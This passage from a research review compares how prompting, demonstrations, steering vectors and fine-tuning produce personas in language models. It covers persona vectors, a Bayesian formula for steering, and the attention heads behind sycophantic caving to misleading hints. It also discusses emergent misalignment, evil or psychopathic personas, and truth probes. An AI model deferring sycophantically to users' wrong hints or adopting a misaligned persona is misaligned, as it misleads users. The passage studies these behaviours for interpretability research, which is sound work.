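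Researchers compute both function vectors and persona vectors by averaging over many prompts, then add the vectors to the residual stream. They average different quantities for each.

| | Function vector | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | Correct demonstrations against shuffled ones, or none | Opposite instructions about a trait |
| Tokens used | The last token of the prompt, before any answer | All tokens of the answer, averaged |
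| Part of the model | The outputs of a few heads, or the whole residual stream | The whole residual stream |
| What it brings out | A rule from input to output, with a right answer | A manner of answering on any topic, scored by a judge |

Persona vectors can be computed from different tokens. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions, one averaged over the prompt, one averaged over the answer, and one taken from the last prompt token alone. The choice of token matters less than the fact that Todd and colleagues' search needs a single correct token whose probability can rise or fall. A question such as what to do with a lost wallet has no such token.

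Some evidence suggests that attention plays a similar part in both cases. Izawa and colleagues traced the sharp turn in the persona vector's direction to the output of a single attention layer in each of two models. Steering at the output of those layers was enough to bring out the persona.

Like a persona, a task can come from instructions or from demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extended the head search to written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and listed the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt. The two lists shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 on average. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, but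 most of the top heads for instructions differ from those for demonstrations.

Adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of this gain may come from making a larger change to the model's activations, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

If personas behave like these tasks, a villain persona could enter the residual stream through largely different heads depending on whether a system prompt describes it or examples imply it. Consistent with this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that different ways of eliciting a persona bring out distinct facets of it. But Davidson and colleagues' tasks have short, checkable answers, so applying their results to character is a guess.

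They also found that instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, but that a vector taken from a post-trained model could steer its base version. So a base model can respond to a direction that it doesn't produce when it reads an instruction. The evil vector in gpt-oss-20b was a similar case.

### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a separate study from the one on persona subspaces, Nadaf (2026) tested whether vectors that make a model answer correctly work where the answer is already visible inside the model. The study covered 12 tasks and six models. Each vector was the difference between the mean last-token activations on prompts with correct demonstrations and on prompts with none. Nadaf looked for the answer with the logit lens, which takes the activations at an earlier layer and converts them into word probabilities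 the way the model's final step does.

Nadaf expected to find cases in which the answer was readable but steering failed. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit that pattern, while in 10, steering worked but the answer was not readable with the lens. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for capital cities at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but at every layer the correct answer was among the lens's ten most likely tokens no more than 5.6% of the time. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, and every decoder failed in the other 5.

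The lens is used to look for an answer, such as "Paris", but a vector that means "name the capital" need not contain any particular city. Nadaf favors this explanation and describes function vectors as instructions to the rest of the network. Decoding the vectors themselves mostly gave incoherent tokens, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Hendel and colleagues found relevant words in some of their vectors, such as "English" and "translate" in a translation vector.

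The effect of steering on later activations also depends on the model. On a task about the colors of objects, steering Mistral's instruct model raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the vector had changed the later activations into a form the lens could read. In Llama and Gemma, successful steering on tasks the lens could not read caused almost no change that the lens could detect. The same change in behavior could therefore come with very different internal changes in different model families. Persona studies need to test separately whether a direction is interpretable and whether it affects behavior, because either can be true without the other.

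### Adding a persona to a task

A role prompt usually asks for a persona and a task together, as in "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the two requests simply add up in the residual stream. Xu ran each model with a neutral persona and a neutral task, then changed only the persona (giving a shift $\Delta_X$), only the task ($\Delta_Y$), or both ($\Delta_{XY}$). If they add up, then

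$$\Delta_{XY} \approx \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$$

With eight detailed personas and six tasks, the combined shift in Gemma-2-2B had a median cosine of 0.82 with the sum of the separate persona and task shifts at the last prompt token, and 0.88 at the first word of the answer. The persona and task shifts had a cosine of only 0.17 with each other at the last prompt token, so the agreement isn't a result of both pointing the same way. Xu then replaced the real activation with the predicted sum, which changed the probabilities of the next ten tokens by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.07 at layer 10 and 0.52 at layer 18. Replacing the persona in the prompt with a neutral one gave a divergence of 3.05.

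These small divergences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the persona's description was still in the prompt and the model could attend to it again at every later token. Xu's control shows this. Without any intervention, 16 of 24 answers contained vocabulary typical of the persona, compared with 14 when the predicted sum was in place and 15 when Xu instead subtracted the persona shift. Deleting the persona from the prompt reduced the count to 1. Most of the persona's influence clearly does not pass through a single activation at the end of the prompt.

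The reverse experiment also had little effect. When Xu put the predicted sum into a prompt that lacked the persona, the divergence from the real persona's answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even the true activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64. One vector at one token can replace the examples for a task with a one-word answer, but it can't replace a persona that the model has to maintain over a longer answer.

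Adding the vector at every token works better, as in ordinary steering. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupations by subtracting a model's activations under its default prompt from those under a role prompt, on the same questions. Adding a vector while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answer raised the share of answers fully in the role by up to 22.8 percentage points, which at best matched the role prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B the gain was at most 7 points, about 20 points short of the prompt. Combining the prompt with the vector at low strength worked best, beating the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 points wherever the answers stayed coherent.

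### Deriving a formula for demonstrations and steering

If text and steering both push a model toward a persona, a formula might predict their joint effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues proposed one in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they published in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They treat the persona as a hypothesis $c$ that competes with its opposite $c'$, and they work in log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log odds of −6 mean about 0.25%. In this form, Bayes' rule is a sum:

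$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Here $x$ is the set of demonstrations. The first term on the right is the prior, meaning how strongly the model leans toward the persona before any demonstrations. It doesn't depend on $x$, so they replace it with a constant $b$.

The second term is the evidence. Every demonstration in their experiments answers as the persona would, so the persona hypothesis fits all of them and its opposite fits none. If each example counted equally, $N$ of them would add an amount proportional to $N$. Earlier studies of very long prompts had found that later examples count for less, following a power law, so the $n$th example adds $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Summing over the examples gives approximately

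$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures how informative the examples are, and $\alpha$ how quickly their value fades.

Steering needs one further assumption, that a linear classifier could read the log odds from the residual stream $h$ as $w\cdot h$ plus a constant. Adding $m$ times the steering direction $d$ then gives

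$$w\cdot(h + m\,d) = w\cdot h + m\,(w\cdot d)$$

The number $w\cdot d$ is the same for every input. Calling it $a$, steering at strength $m$ adds $a\,m$ to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

$$\text{log odds of the persona} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior and demonstrations as evidence. The formula alone can't justify those names, since $a\,m$ is just the third term in a sum. Its testable prediction is that the same steering shifts the log odds equally whether the prompt has no demonstrations or a hundred.

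### A worked example

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach 0. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Take the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, so that the evidence from $N$ demonstrations is $\sqrt N$. Without steering, the crossover comes when $\sqrt N = 6$, at 36 demonstrations. Steering toward the persona with $m = 1$ leaves a gap of 4, which takes 16 demonstrations. Steering away from it with $m = -1$ widens the gap to 8, which takes 64. Converting the log odds back to probabilities gives this table:

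| Demonstrations | Steering away ($m=-1$) | No steering | Steering toward ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same steering raises the persona's probability by less than 2 percentage points with no demonstrations and by 38 points with 16. Someone who tested steering only on an empty prompt would conclude that it has little effect.

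### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of persona questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona answers "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers. The steering vector was a difference in means at the final token, so it is a persona direction extracted the way a function vector is.

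For each set, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts at each of 725 combinations of steering strength and number of demonstrations. They fitted the four constants on most of these averages and predicted the rest. Across the five sets, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97. The fit was about as good in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the crossover correlation was lower in Qwen, at 0.91. The 70B model took on the personas after only a few demonstrations.

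These numbers are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Each round held out two or three neighboring steering strengths, so the formula was mostly interpolating between strengths it had already been fitted to, and it was never tested on an unseen number of demonstrations. The results are also averages over many prompts, and a single conversation may behave less regularly.

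A good fit also doesn't show that the model reasons by Bayes' rule, because other curves have nearly the same shape. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three alternatives on small models trained on synthetic data. All four fitted the full curves about equally well, but the Bayesian one did best on the harder test of predicting the rest of each curve from its first 5%. That formula counts every example equally, as if $\alpha$ were 0. Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives each additional example less weight to match observed learning curves, but a strict Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would not discount them.

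*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) provides direct evidence of another departure from Bayes' rule in a different setting. Models were given arithmetic problems along with an answer proposed by a tool or a user. Bayes' rule gives the prior log odds a weight of 1, but the models gave them a weight of 0.20 to 0.65. In the worked example, a weight of 0.4 would change $b$ from −6 to −2.4 and lower the crossover from 36 demonstrations to about 6. These weights may not apply to demonstrations of a character, which differ from proposed answers. But the fitted $b$ could include such a discount undetected, because nearly all the prompts used to fit it contained demonstrations.

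### Where the formula stops working

The formula holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was regular for strengths between −3 and 3 on the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond some strength, the answers drifted toward 50% regardless of the prompt. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Yes-or-no questions are also an easy test. They measure whether a model endorses a description of itself, not whether it would give harmful advice to a stranger. GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort showed that a model's claimed identity and its behavior can differ widely. Bigelow and colleagues got a correlation of 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, but that task required the model to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news, not to adopt a persona.

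Two results from other experiments don't fit the formula. Since $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ can only grow with $N$, the formula can't produce the drop in misalignment that Liu and colleagues saw in Gemini as reckless examples accumulated. Since $a\,m$ is constant, a steered role should last as long as the steering does, unless the conversation supplies evidence against it. But in Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' 30-turn conversations, the steered role in Qwen faded at about the same rate as a prompted one.

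The most important gap for comparing mechanisms is that demonstrations and steering can have additive effects on behavior without sharing a direction. Changes along two different directions can still add their effects on the log odds, as long as the part of the model that computes the log odds responds to both. If demonstrations moved the model along the steering vector, a vector extracted after many demonstrations ought to work at least as well as one extracted from a single question. Bigelow and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on the psychopathy questions, scaling all the vectors to the same length. The vectors extracted with demonstrations in the prompt were weaker, and their cosine similarity with the original vector dropped suddenly after one example. They call the weaker effect counterintuitive and leave it unexplained.

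### Training as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, and their formula has no term for training. One could add training by letting it change $b$, as the persona selection model suggests, and Berczi and colleagues proposed a version of this. Marks and colleagues add that training can supply evidence for a persona without showing examples of its behavior. In an experiment they cite, a model was trained on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no German answers in that training.

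The extension makes a testable prediction. If narrow fine-tuning raises $b$ from −6 to −2 in the worked example, the crossover falls from 36 demonstrations to 4, and the persona's probability with no demonstrations rises from 0.25% to 12%. If fine-tuning instead doubles $\gamma$, so that the model learns more from each demonstration, the crossover falls to 9, but the probability with no demonstrations stays at 0.25%. Fitting the whole curve before and after fine-tuning would distinguish a change in $b$ from a change in $\gamma$.

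Arora and colleagues came closest to doing this, though they studied training that suppresses a behavior. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of harmful demonstrations. Post-training lowered the prior probability of the harmful behavior but not how readily the model learned it from the examples, which is the pattern a change in $b$ alone would produce. They inferred this from output probabilities, so it doesn't identify which directions or heads post-training changed.

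Their synthetic experiments gave less clear-cut results. They trained small models on sequences from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on sequences from only one. A little fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior toward the favored process. With more fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting sequences from the other four, so the prior was not all that had changed. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

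## The same attention heads under prompting and training: the case of sycophancy

Testing whether prompting and fine-tuning act through the same attention heads requires applying both to one model and measuring the same behavior. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), a different team from the one behind *Position*, made the most direct comparison of this kind in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, using sycophancy as the behavior. They took a base model that rarely gave in to misleading hints in chat format, induced sycophancy once by fine-tuning and once by prompting, and checked which heads it depended on in each case.

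### Finding the heads that respond to a hint

The test uses multiple-choice questions in two versions. One is the plain question. The other adds a hint that points to a wrong option without giving any real evidence for it. There are four kinds of hint:

- a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong label

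A model "caves" when it answers the plain question correctly but chooses the hinted option once the hint is there. Post-trained models caved to all four kinds, at rates from 4% to 98%. Because a hint can also have an effect too small to change the answer, Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility as well, which is the rise in the probability of the hinted option $X$:

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{question with hint}) - p(X \mid \text{question alone})$$

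They found the responsible heads by activation patching. They ran the plain question and recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Then they ran the version with the hint, replaced one head's output with the recorded one, and checked whether the correct answer came back. Haseeb and Tahir's swap for misaligned models works similarly but moves outputs between two models, whereas here both runs use the same weights and only the prompt differs.

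Patching the eight highest-ranked heads together restored 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. The four kinds of hint share most of these heads. When one kind was left out of the search, the heads found with the other three still restored 60% to 98% of the answers it had changed, in the two models tested. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread across more heads, and the top eight restored only 44%.

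Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it attends most often to the letter of the hinted option, and a writer if patching it restores many answers but it usually attends elsewhere. They tested whether readers pass the hint on to writers in only one model, Gemma-2-2b, where writers passed on the effects of random heads as well as those of readers.

### A behavior that was there before post-training

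The Llama-3.1-8B base model is sycophantic even without post-training, which is often blamed for the behavior. In plain text, which the base and instruct models both read well, the base model caved on 75% of 173 questions and the instruct model on 58%. In chat format, the base model never caved and the instruct model caved 48% of the time, which seems to implicate post-training. But the base model can barely answer questions in that format, so the comparison covers only the 40 questions that both models could answer.

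The heads responsible for caving also seem to predate post-training. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a post-trained model. Query weights determine what a head attends to, and output weights determine what it writes into the residual stream. The model still caved at about the same rate, 81% to 82% compared with 80%, so the difference between the two models doesn't lie in those weights. But the copied heads still received their input from earlier, post-trained layers, so post-training may still have changed their behavior.

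### Two hundred examples or eight turns of dialogue

For the trained version, the team fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. For the prompted version, they left the base model's weights unchanged and put eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question. They then measured how often each version chose the hinted option on questions where a post-trained model gives in to the hint.

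| | Fine-tuning on 200 examples | Eight dialogue turns in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted option chosen | 86% to 94% in three runs | 69%, up from 22% |
| Changed answers restored by patching the main heads | 54% to 73% | 53% |
| Restored by patching three readers alone | At most 4% | 2% |
| Restored by patching random heads | At most 3% | 2% on average, at most 7% |

Tulu-3, a public post-training recipe, starts from the same base model and uses 939,000 examples in its full supervised stage. The resulting model chose the hinted option 80% of the time. Training on 200 examples was enough to match that rate, and even 200 examples of code gave rates of 81% to 91%.

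This is good evidence that prompting and fine-tuning depend on some of the same components, which few other studies of prompted and trained behavior test. But the patch for the fine-tuned models covered eight heads and the patch for the prompted model covered six, and although the sets overlap, two of the three readers in the smaller set are not in the larger one. The team also chose the heads by studying the finished instruct model. A fresh search in each condition might find other heads that matter in only one of them, since patching left almost half of the prompted effect in place.

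The figures of 69% and 86% to 94% also include questions that the models could not answer without the hint. With the dialogue turns, the base model answered 32% of the plain questions correctly, compared with about half for the fine-tuned models. The patching results don't have this problem, because they cover only questions that the models answered correctly before the hint was added.

### Why ordinary dialogue has this effect

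Neither the 200 examples nor the eight turns show anyone giving in to a hint, so the models can't have copied the behavior from them. According to the persona selection model, ordinary assistant dialogue is evidence that the speaker is an assistant, and assistants tend to defer to their users, so the models take on deference as part of that character.

A control experiment supports part of this. Gupta and colleagues rewrote the eight exchanges as question-and-answer pairs inside a single user message, without the markers that divide a chat into turns. They used 383 test questions, fixed before they ran any model.

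| Model and prompt | Plain questions answered correctly | Susceptibility | Caved, among questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 48% | 31 points | 77% of 183 |
| Base model, chat format | 3% | 6 points | 0% of 11 |
| Base model, chat format, eight dialogue turns | 25% | 14 points | 46% of 97 |
| Base model, chat format, same texts without turns | 14% | 4 points | 0% of 53 |
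| Tulu-3 supervised model, chat format | 56% | 47 points | 63% of 216 |

The chat turns matter, since the same words without them had no effect on susceptibility. But the top row doesn't fit the persona explanation well. In plain text, where nothing suggests an assistant, the base model follows hints more often than the post-trained model does in chat. A simpler account is that the base model follows hints wherever it can answer questions. Dialogue turns and fine-tuning both make it better at answering in chat format, and the existing heads then respond to hints there too. The effect of the code examples fits this account better, because those examples have little to do with deference.

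Prompting raised susceptibility less than supervised training did, to 14 points after eight turns compared with 47 points after training. The turns had an even smaller effect in Gemma-2-2b, which caved on 7 of 42 questions with them and on none when given the same texts without turns.

Later training can strengthen the behavior. In the last stage of two public post-training recipes, developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that can be checked. Susceptibility rose over this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after this stage, in six middle layers just below the first reader head. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the swap moved each model's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In a second round of controls, swapping six random layers, chosen to exclude the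 middle layers and those containing the main heads, always moved it less than 30% of the way.

Training can therefore strengthen a trait by changing the layers before the heads that carry it. This complicates the hypothesis that prompting and fine-tuning reach one direction through different heads, since the same heads can receive their signal from different places. The swap compared two trained models, so it doesn't show whether dialogue turns also act through the middle layers.

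### Outside multiple choice

The heads matter much less when the model writes its answer freely. Gupta and colleagues asked trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief, and measured the model's preference between the right and wrong answers, written as words instead of option letters. Patching the heads restored 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama it restored 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Patching worked better when the model took back a correct answer after the user challenged it in a second turn, restoring 75% of those answers in Gemma and 44% in Llama.

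Emergent misalignment appears in long, open-ended answers, so it resembles the case where these sycophancy heads have the least effect. Caving is also a mild fault that produces a wrong letter on a question with a known answer, whereas a villainous persona has to stay consistent over many sentences and subjects. Haseeb and Tahir's three shared heads are a better place to look for a misaligned persona, but they were found in fine-tuned models, and nobody has yet patched them in a model made misaligned by a prompt.

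### How similar the two shifts are

Gupta and colleagues also compared the two methods by direction. At the last token of the prompt, they averaged the residual stream over questions without hints and computed two shifts from the same starting point:

$$v_{\text{trained}} = \bar h_{\text{supervised}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}, \qquad v_{\text{prompted}} = \bar h_{\text{base with turns}} - \bar h_{\text{base}}$$

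The trained shift comes from the full Tulu-3 supervised model, not from the short runs with 200 examples. Each shift was computed on half of the questions, then added to the unmodified base model and tested on 120 others. Of those 120, 45 repeated a question from the first half with a different kind of hint. This was done separately at layers 12 and 14.

| Direction added to the base model | Cosine with the trained shift (layers 12 and 14) | Hinted option chosen |
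|---|---|---|
| None | | 18% |
| Trained shift | 1 | 87% and 88% |
| Prompted shift | 0.64 and 0.72 | 53% and 62% |
| Trained shift, measured on ordinary chat prompts | 0.70 and 0.68 | 28% |
| Random direction | About 0 | 18% and 17% |

A cosine of 0.64 to 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 to 50 degrees, far closer than chance would produce, and both shifts made the base model follow hints. Taken alone, these rows seem to strongly support a shared direction.

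The fourth row shows why the cosine is not enough. It reports how supervised training moved the model on ordinary chat prompts rather than multiple-choice questions. This shift was about as close to the trained shift as the prompted shift was, but adding it raised the hinted answers only from 18% to 28%. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn that the cosine alone is not very informative. The row also shows that fine-tuning moves the model in somewhat different directions on different kinds of text, so there is no single fine-tuning shift to compare with a prompt's. Here those directions differed from each other about as much as the trained shift differed from the prompted one.

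The trained shift isn't a pure measure of sycophancy either, because the team computed it without any hints. After they added this one vector at a single token, the base model chose the hinted option more often than the supervised model, which did so 78% of the time on these questions. But with the vector added, the base model answered only 40% of the plain questions correctly, compared with 79% for the supervised model.

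### What a cosine can guarantee

A short calculation shows how a cosine of 0.7 can go with a weak effect. For a small push, the effect of a direction on behavior is roughly its dot product with a fixed vector $g$, the direction in which the behavior increases fastest. Suppose a vector $a$ works, and its cosine with $g$ is $s$. Another vector $b$ has cosine $c$ with $a$. Since the angle between $b$ and $g$ can be as large as the sum of the other two angles, $b$ is certain to push the behavior the same way only if

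$$c > \sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.3, $c$ has to exceed 0.95. A cosine of 0.7 between $a$ and $b$ gives a guarantee only if $s$ is above 0.71, meaning that the steering vector consists mostly of what matters for the behavior. Vectors built by averaging activations also reflect format, length and subject matter, so their $s$ may be well below 0.71.

The same geometry allows very different vectors to have the same effect. Two vectors that each have cosine $s$ with $g$ can have a cosine with each other as low as $2s^2 - 1$, which is −0.82 for $s$ = 0.3. In Soligo's experiments, for example, two nearly perpendicular vectors each made a model misaligned.

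### Unlike directions with similar effects

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* trained a single steering vector to teach a model facts about codenames, for example that "City 12345" behaves like a particular real city. Steering with the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for the codename also worked well in early layers, yet the trained vectors had very low cosines with this difference. In a similar task, where the codename stood for a mathematical function, training with different random seeds produced vectors that had low cosines with one another. Since repeating the same training can produce such different directions, a low cosine between the directions from training and prompting is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A fair baseline would be the cosine between two fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed.

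*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* supplements its proof with an experiment on five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, in two small models. For each trait, the researchers built one vector from a difference in means and another from the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the text they produced scored almost the same for the trait, with gaps of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also score alike, which is a real possibility when they point in opposing directions.

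In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviors from seven differently worded types of prompt. The vectors often differed in direction, and no type was clearly the most effective. Cosine similarity was still useful within a single dataset, where steering worked better when the individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

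When the strength of steering depends on the context, even an arbitrary direction can work. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction fixed at each layer and trained only a second vector, which reads the current activation and sets the strength:

$$h \rightarrow h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\, d$$

This has almost the same form as a rank-1 adapter. With a direction $d$ derived from examples of the target behavior, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.5% accuracy across 11 tasks such as translation and step-by-step reasoning. With a random $d$ it still averaged 72.4%, compared with 32.0% for a random direction at constant strength.

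Hsu and colleagues then checked whether the directions that LoRA learns could detect the concept in a prompt. Averaged over layers, the learned directions were right 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for directions built for detection. So the direction that an adapter writes may not be the one in which the model represents the concept. Its cosine similarity with a persona vector could then be low even if both lead to the same persona. These adapters learned from only ten examples per task, and none of the tasks concerned character.

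### Unlike directions with different effects

Low cosines can also reflect a real difference between directions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors that reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning. The researchers trained two new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to an effective one, at layers 14 and 15. Neither matched its performance, so an effective direction can't always be replaced by a perpendicular one.

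The clearest case concerns the trait of risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for it in nine ways and tested them in four models. They measured each model's self-description on two questionnaires and its behavior in two gambling games. Directions built from descriptions of a personality, including those made with the persona-vector method, changed self-description more than random directions could explain in 31 of 40 tests, but did so for behavior in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but self-description only weakly.

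The directions for self-description and for behavior were nearly perpendicular, and removing one from the other left 92% to 102% of the other's effect. So any persona vector taken from prompts might match what a fine-tuned model says about its character but not what it does.

### Comparing whole activations

Some studies compare activations as a whole, without first isolating a direction. Of these, *Personality Vector* is the most favorable to a shared mechanism. Partly because the cosine similarity between the activations of prompted and fine-tuned models stayed above 0.90, it concludes that the original model already represents the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, and that fine-tuning brings them out.

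But that cosine compares whole activations rather than the shifts in them. If two shifts were perpendicular to each other and to the original activation, and each was 30% as long as that activation, the cosine between the two shifted activations would still be 1/1.09, or about 0.92. The comparison could therefore pass even if the instruction and fine-tuning shifted the activations in unrelated directions.

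Their results on weights also show that much of what a personality fine-tune changes may be unrelated to the trait. They subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights, which gave ten weight changes, one each for the high and low versions of five traits. All ten overlapped, with cosines above 0.3. Subtracting the change for high extraversion from the original model lowered its extraversion score, as expected. Subtracting the change for low extraversion should have raised the score but instead lowered it slightly, and the same happened with the other four traits. The researchers attribute the overlap to the conversational style that all the training dialogues share.

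Other measures compare how a model arranges many texts relative to one another. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of the work on personas, did this with about 9,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The models either saw five worked examples in the prompt or were fine-tuned to a similar accuracy. With the examples, the early layers grouped the questions by subject. On a scale from 0 (no match with the subjects) to 1 (a perfect match), Llama 3 8B scored 0.82 with examples and less than 0.27 without. Fine-tuning changed the early layers little but made the late layers group the questions by answer letter.

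Prompting and fine-tuning can give equally good answers with very different internal arrangements. The pool held only five examples per subject, so questions on the same subject would have shared much of their text. Some of the grouping by subject may therefore come from the prompts.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They turned each of three models into six experts, on subjects such as numbers, space and social life, once with a system prompt and once with LoRA, and measured how far apart the six experts were while processing stories. Fine-tuning moved them 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

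The comparison uses centered kernel alignment, which checks whether two models represent the same pairs of texts as similar. It subtracts each model's average activation first, so adding the same vector to every text's activation does not change the score. The larger separation after fine-tuning must therefore come from changes that vary from text to text, which a persona vector added at that layer could not produce. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning is equivalent to adding a constant steering vector, at least for subject-expert personas, which require knowledge as well as a manner.

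A larger change did not mean a better match to the brain, however. Sourati and colleagues used the experts to predict activity in the brain regions linked to each subject, and the prompted and fine-tuned experts did about equally well overall. Prompting worked better for space and fine-tuning for numbers. In the fine-tuned models, greater separation between the experts' predictions was associated with a poorer match to brain activity.

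## What prompted and trained personas change in a model's representation of truth

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists, but it may still represent that claim as false. If a prompted Darwin and a fine-tuned Darwin both defend the aether but only one represents it as real, the same behavior comes from different internal changes. Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black looked for such differences in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), comparing several ways of giving a model a persona with emergent misalignment.

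### Turning activations into a truth score

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in activation space. Sturgeon's team trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from that work. The probe takes the residual stream $h$ at the last token of a statement and computes a score

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

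where training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that true statements score high. A change of prompt format can raise or lower every score at once, so the team rescaled them:

$$c(h) = \frac{s(h)-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of known false and true statements in the same model, so $c$ is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The lift is the rise in $c$ from the original model to the changed one.

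In a made-up example, false statements average −3 and true ones average 5 in the original model, so a claim that scores −1 has $c$ = 2/8 = 0.25. If the averages after fine-tuning are −2 and 4 and the claim scores 1, $c$ is 3/6 = 0.5, and the lift is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, so the team trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. For prompted personas, they used the original model's probe because prompting doesn't change the weights.

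### Historical characters and their false beliefs

The team chose historical characters because their beliefs are fairly well known and modern science contradicts some of them. For each of 15 characters, they had a language model write 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of these differ in whether the statement is true today and whether the character would accept it. For Darwin, examples are:

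| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is within the top row. Both kinds of statement are false and cover similar topics, so a difference between them should come from the character.

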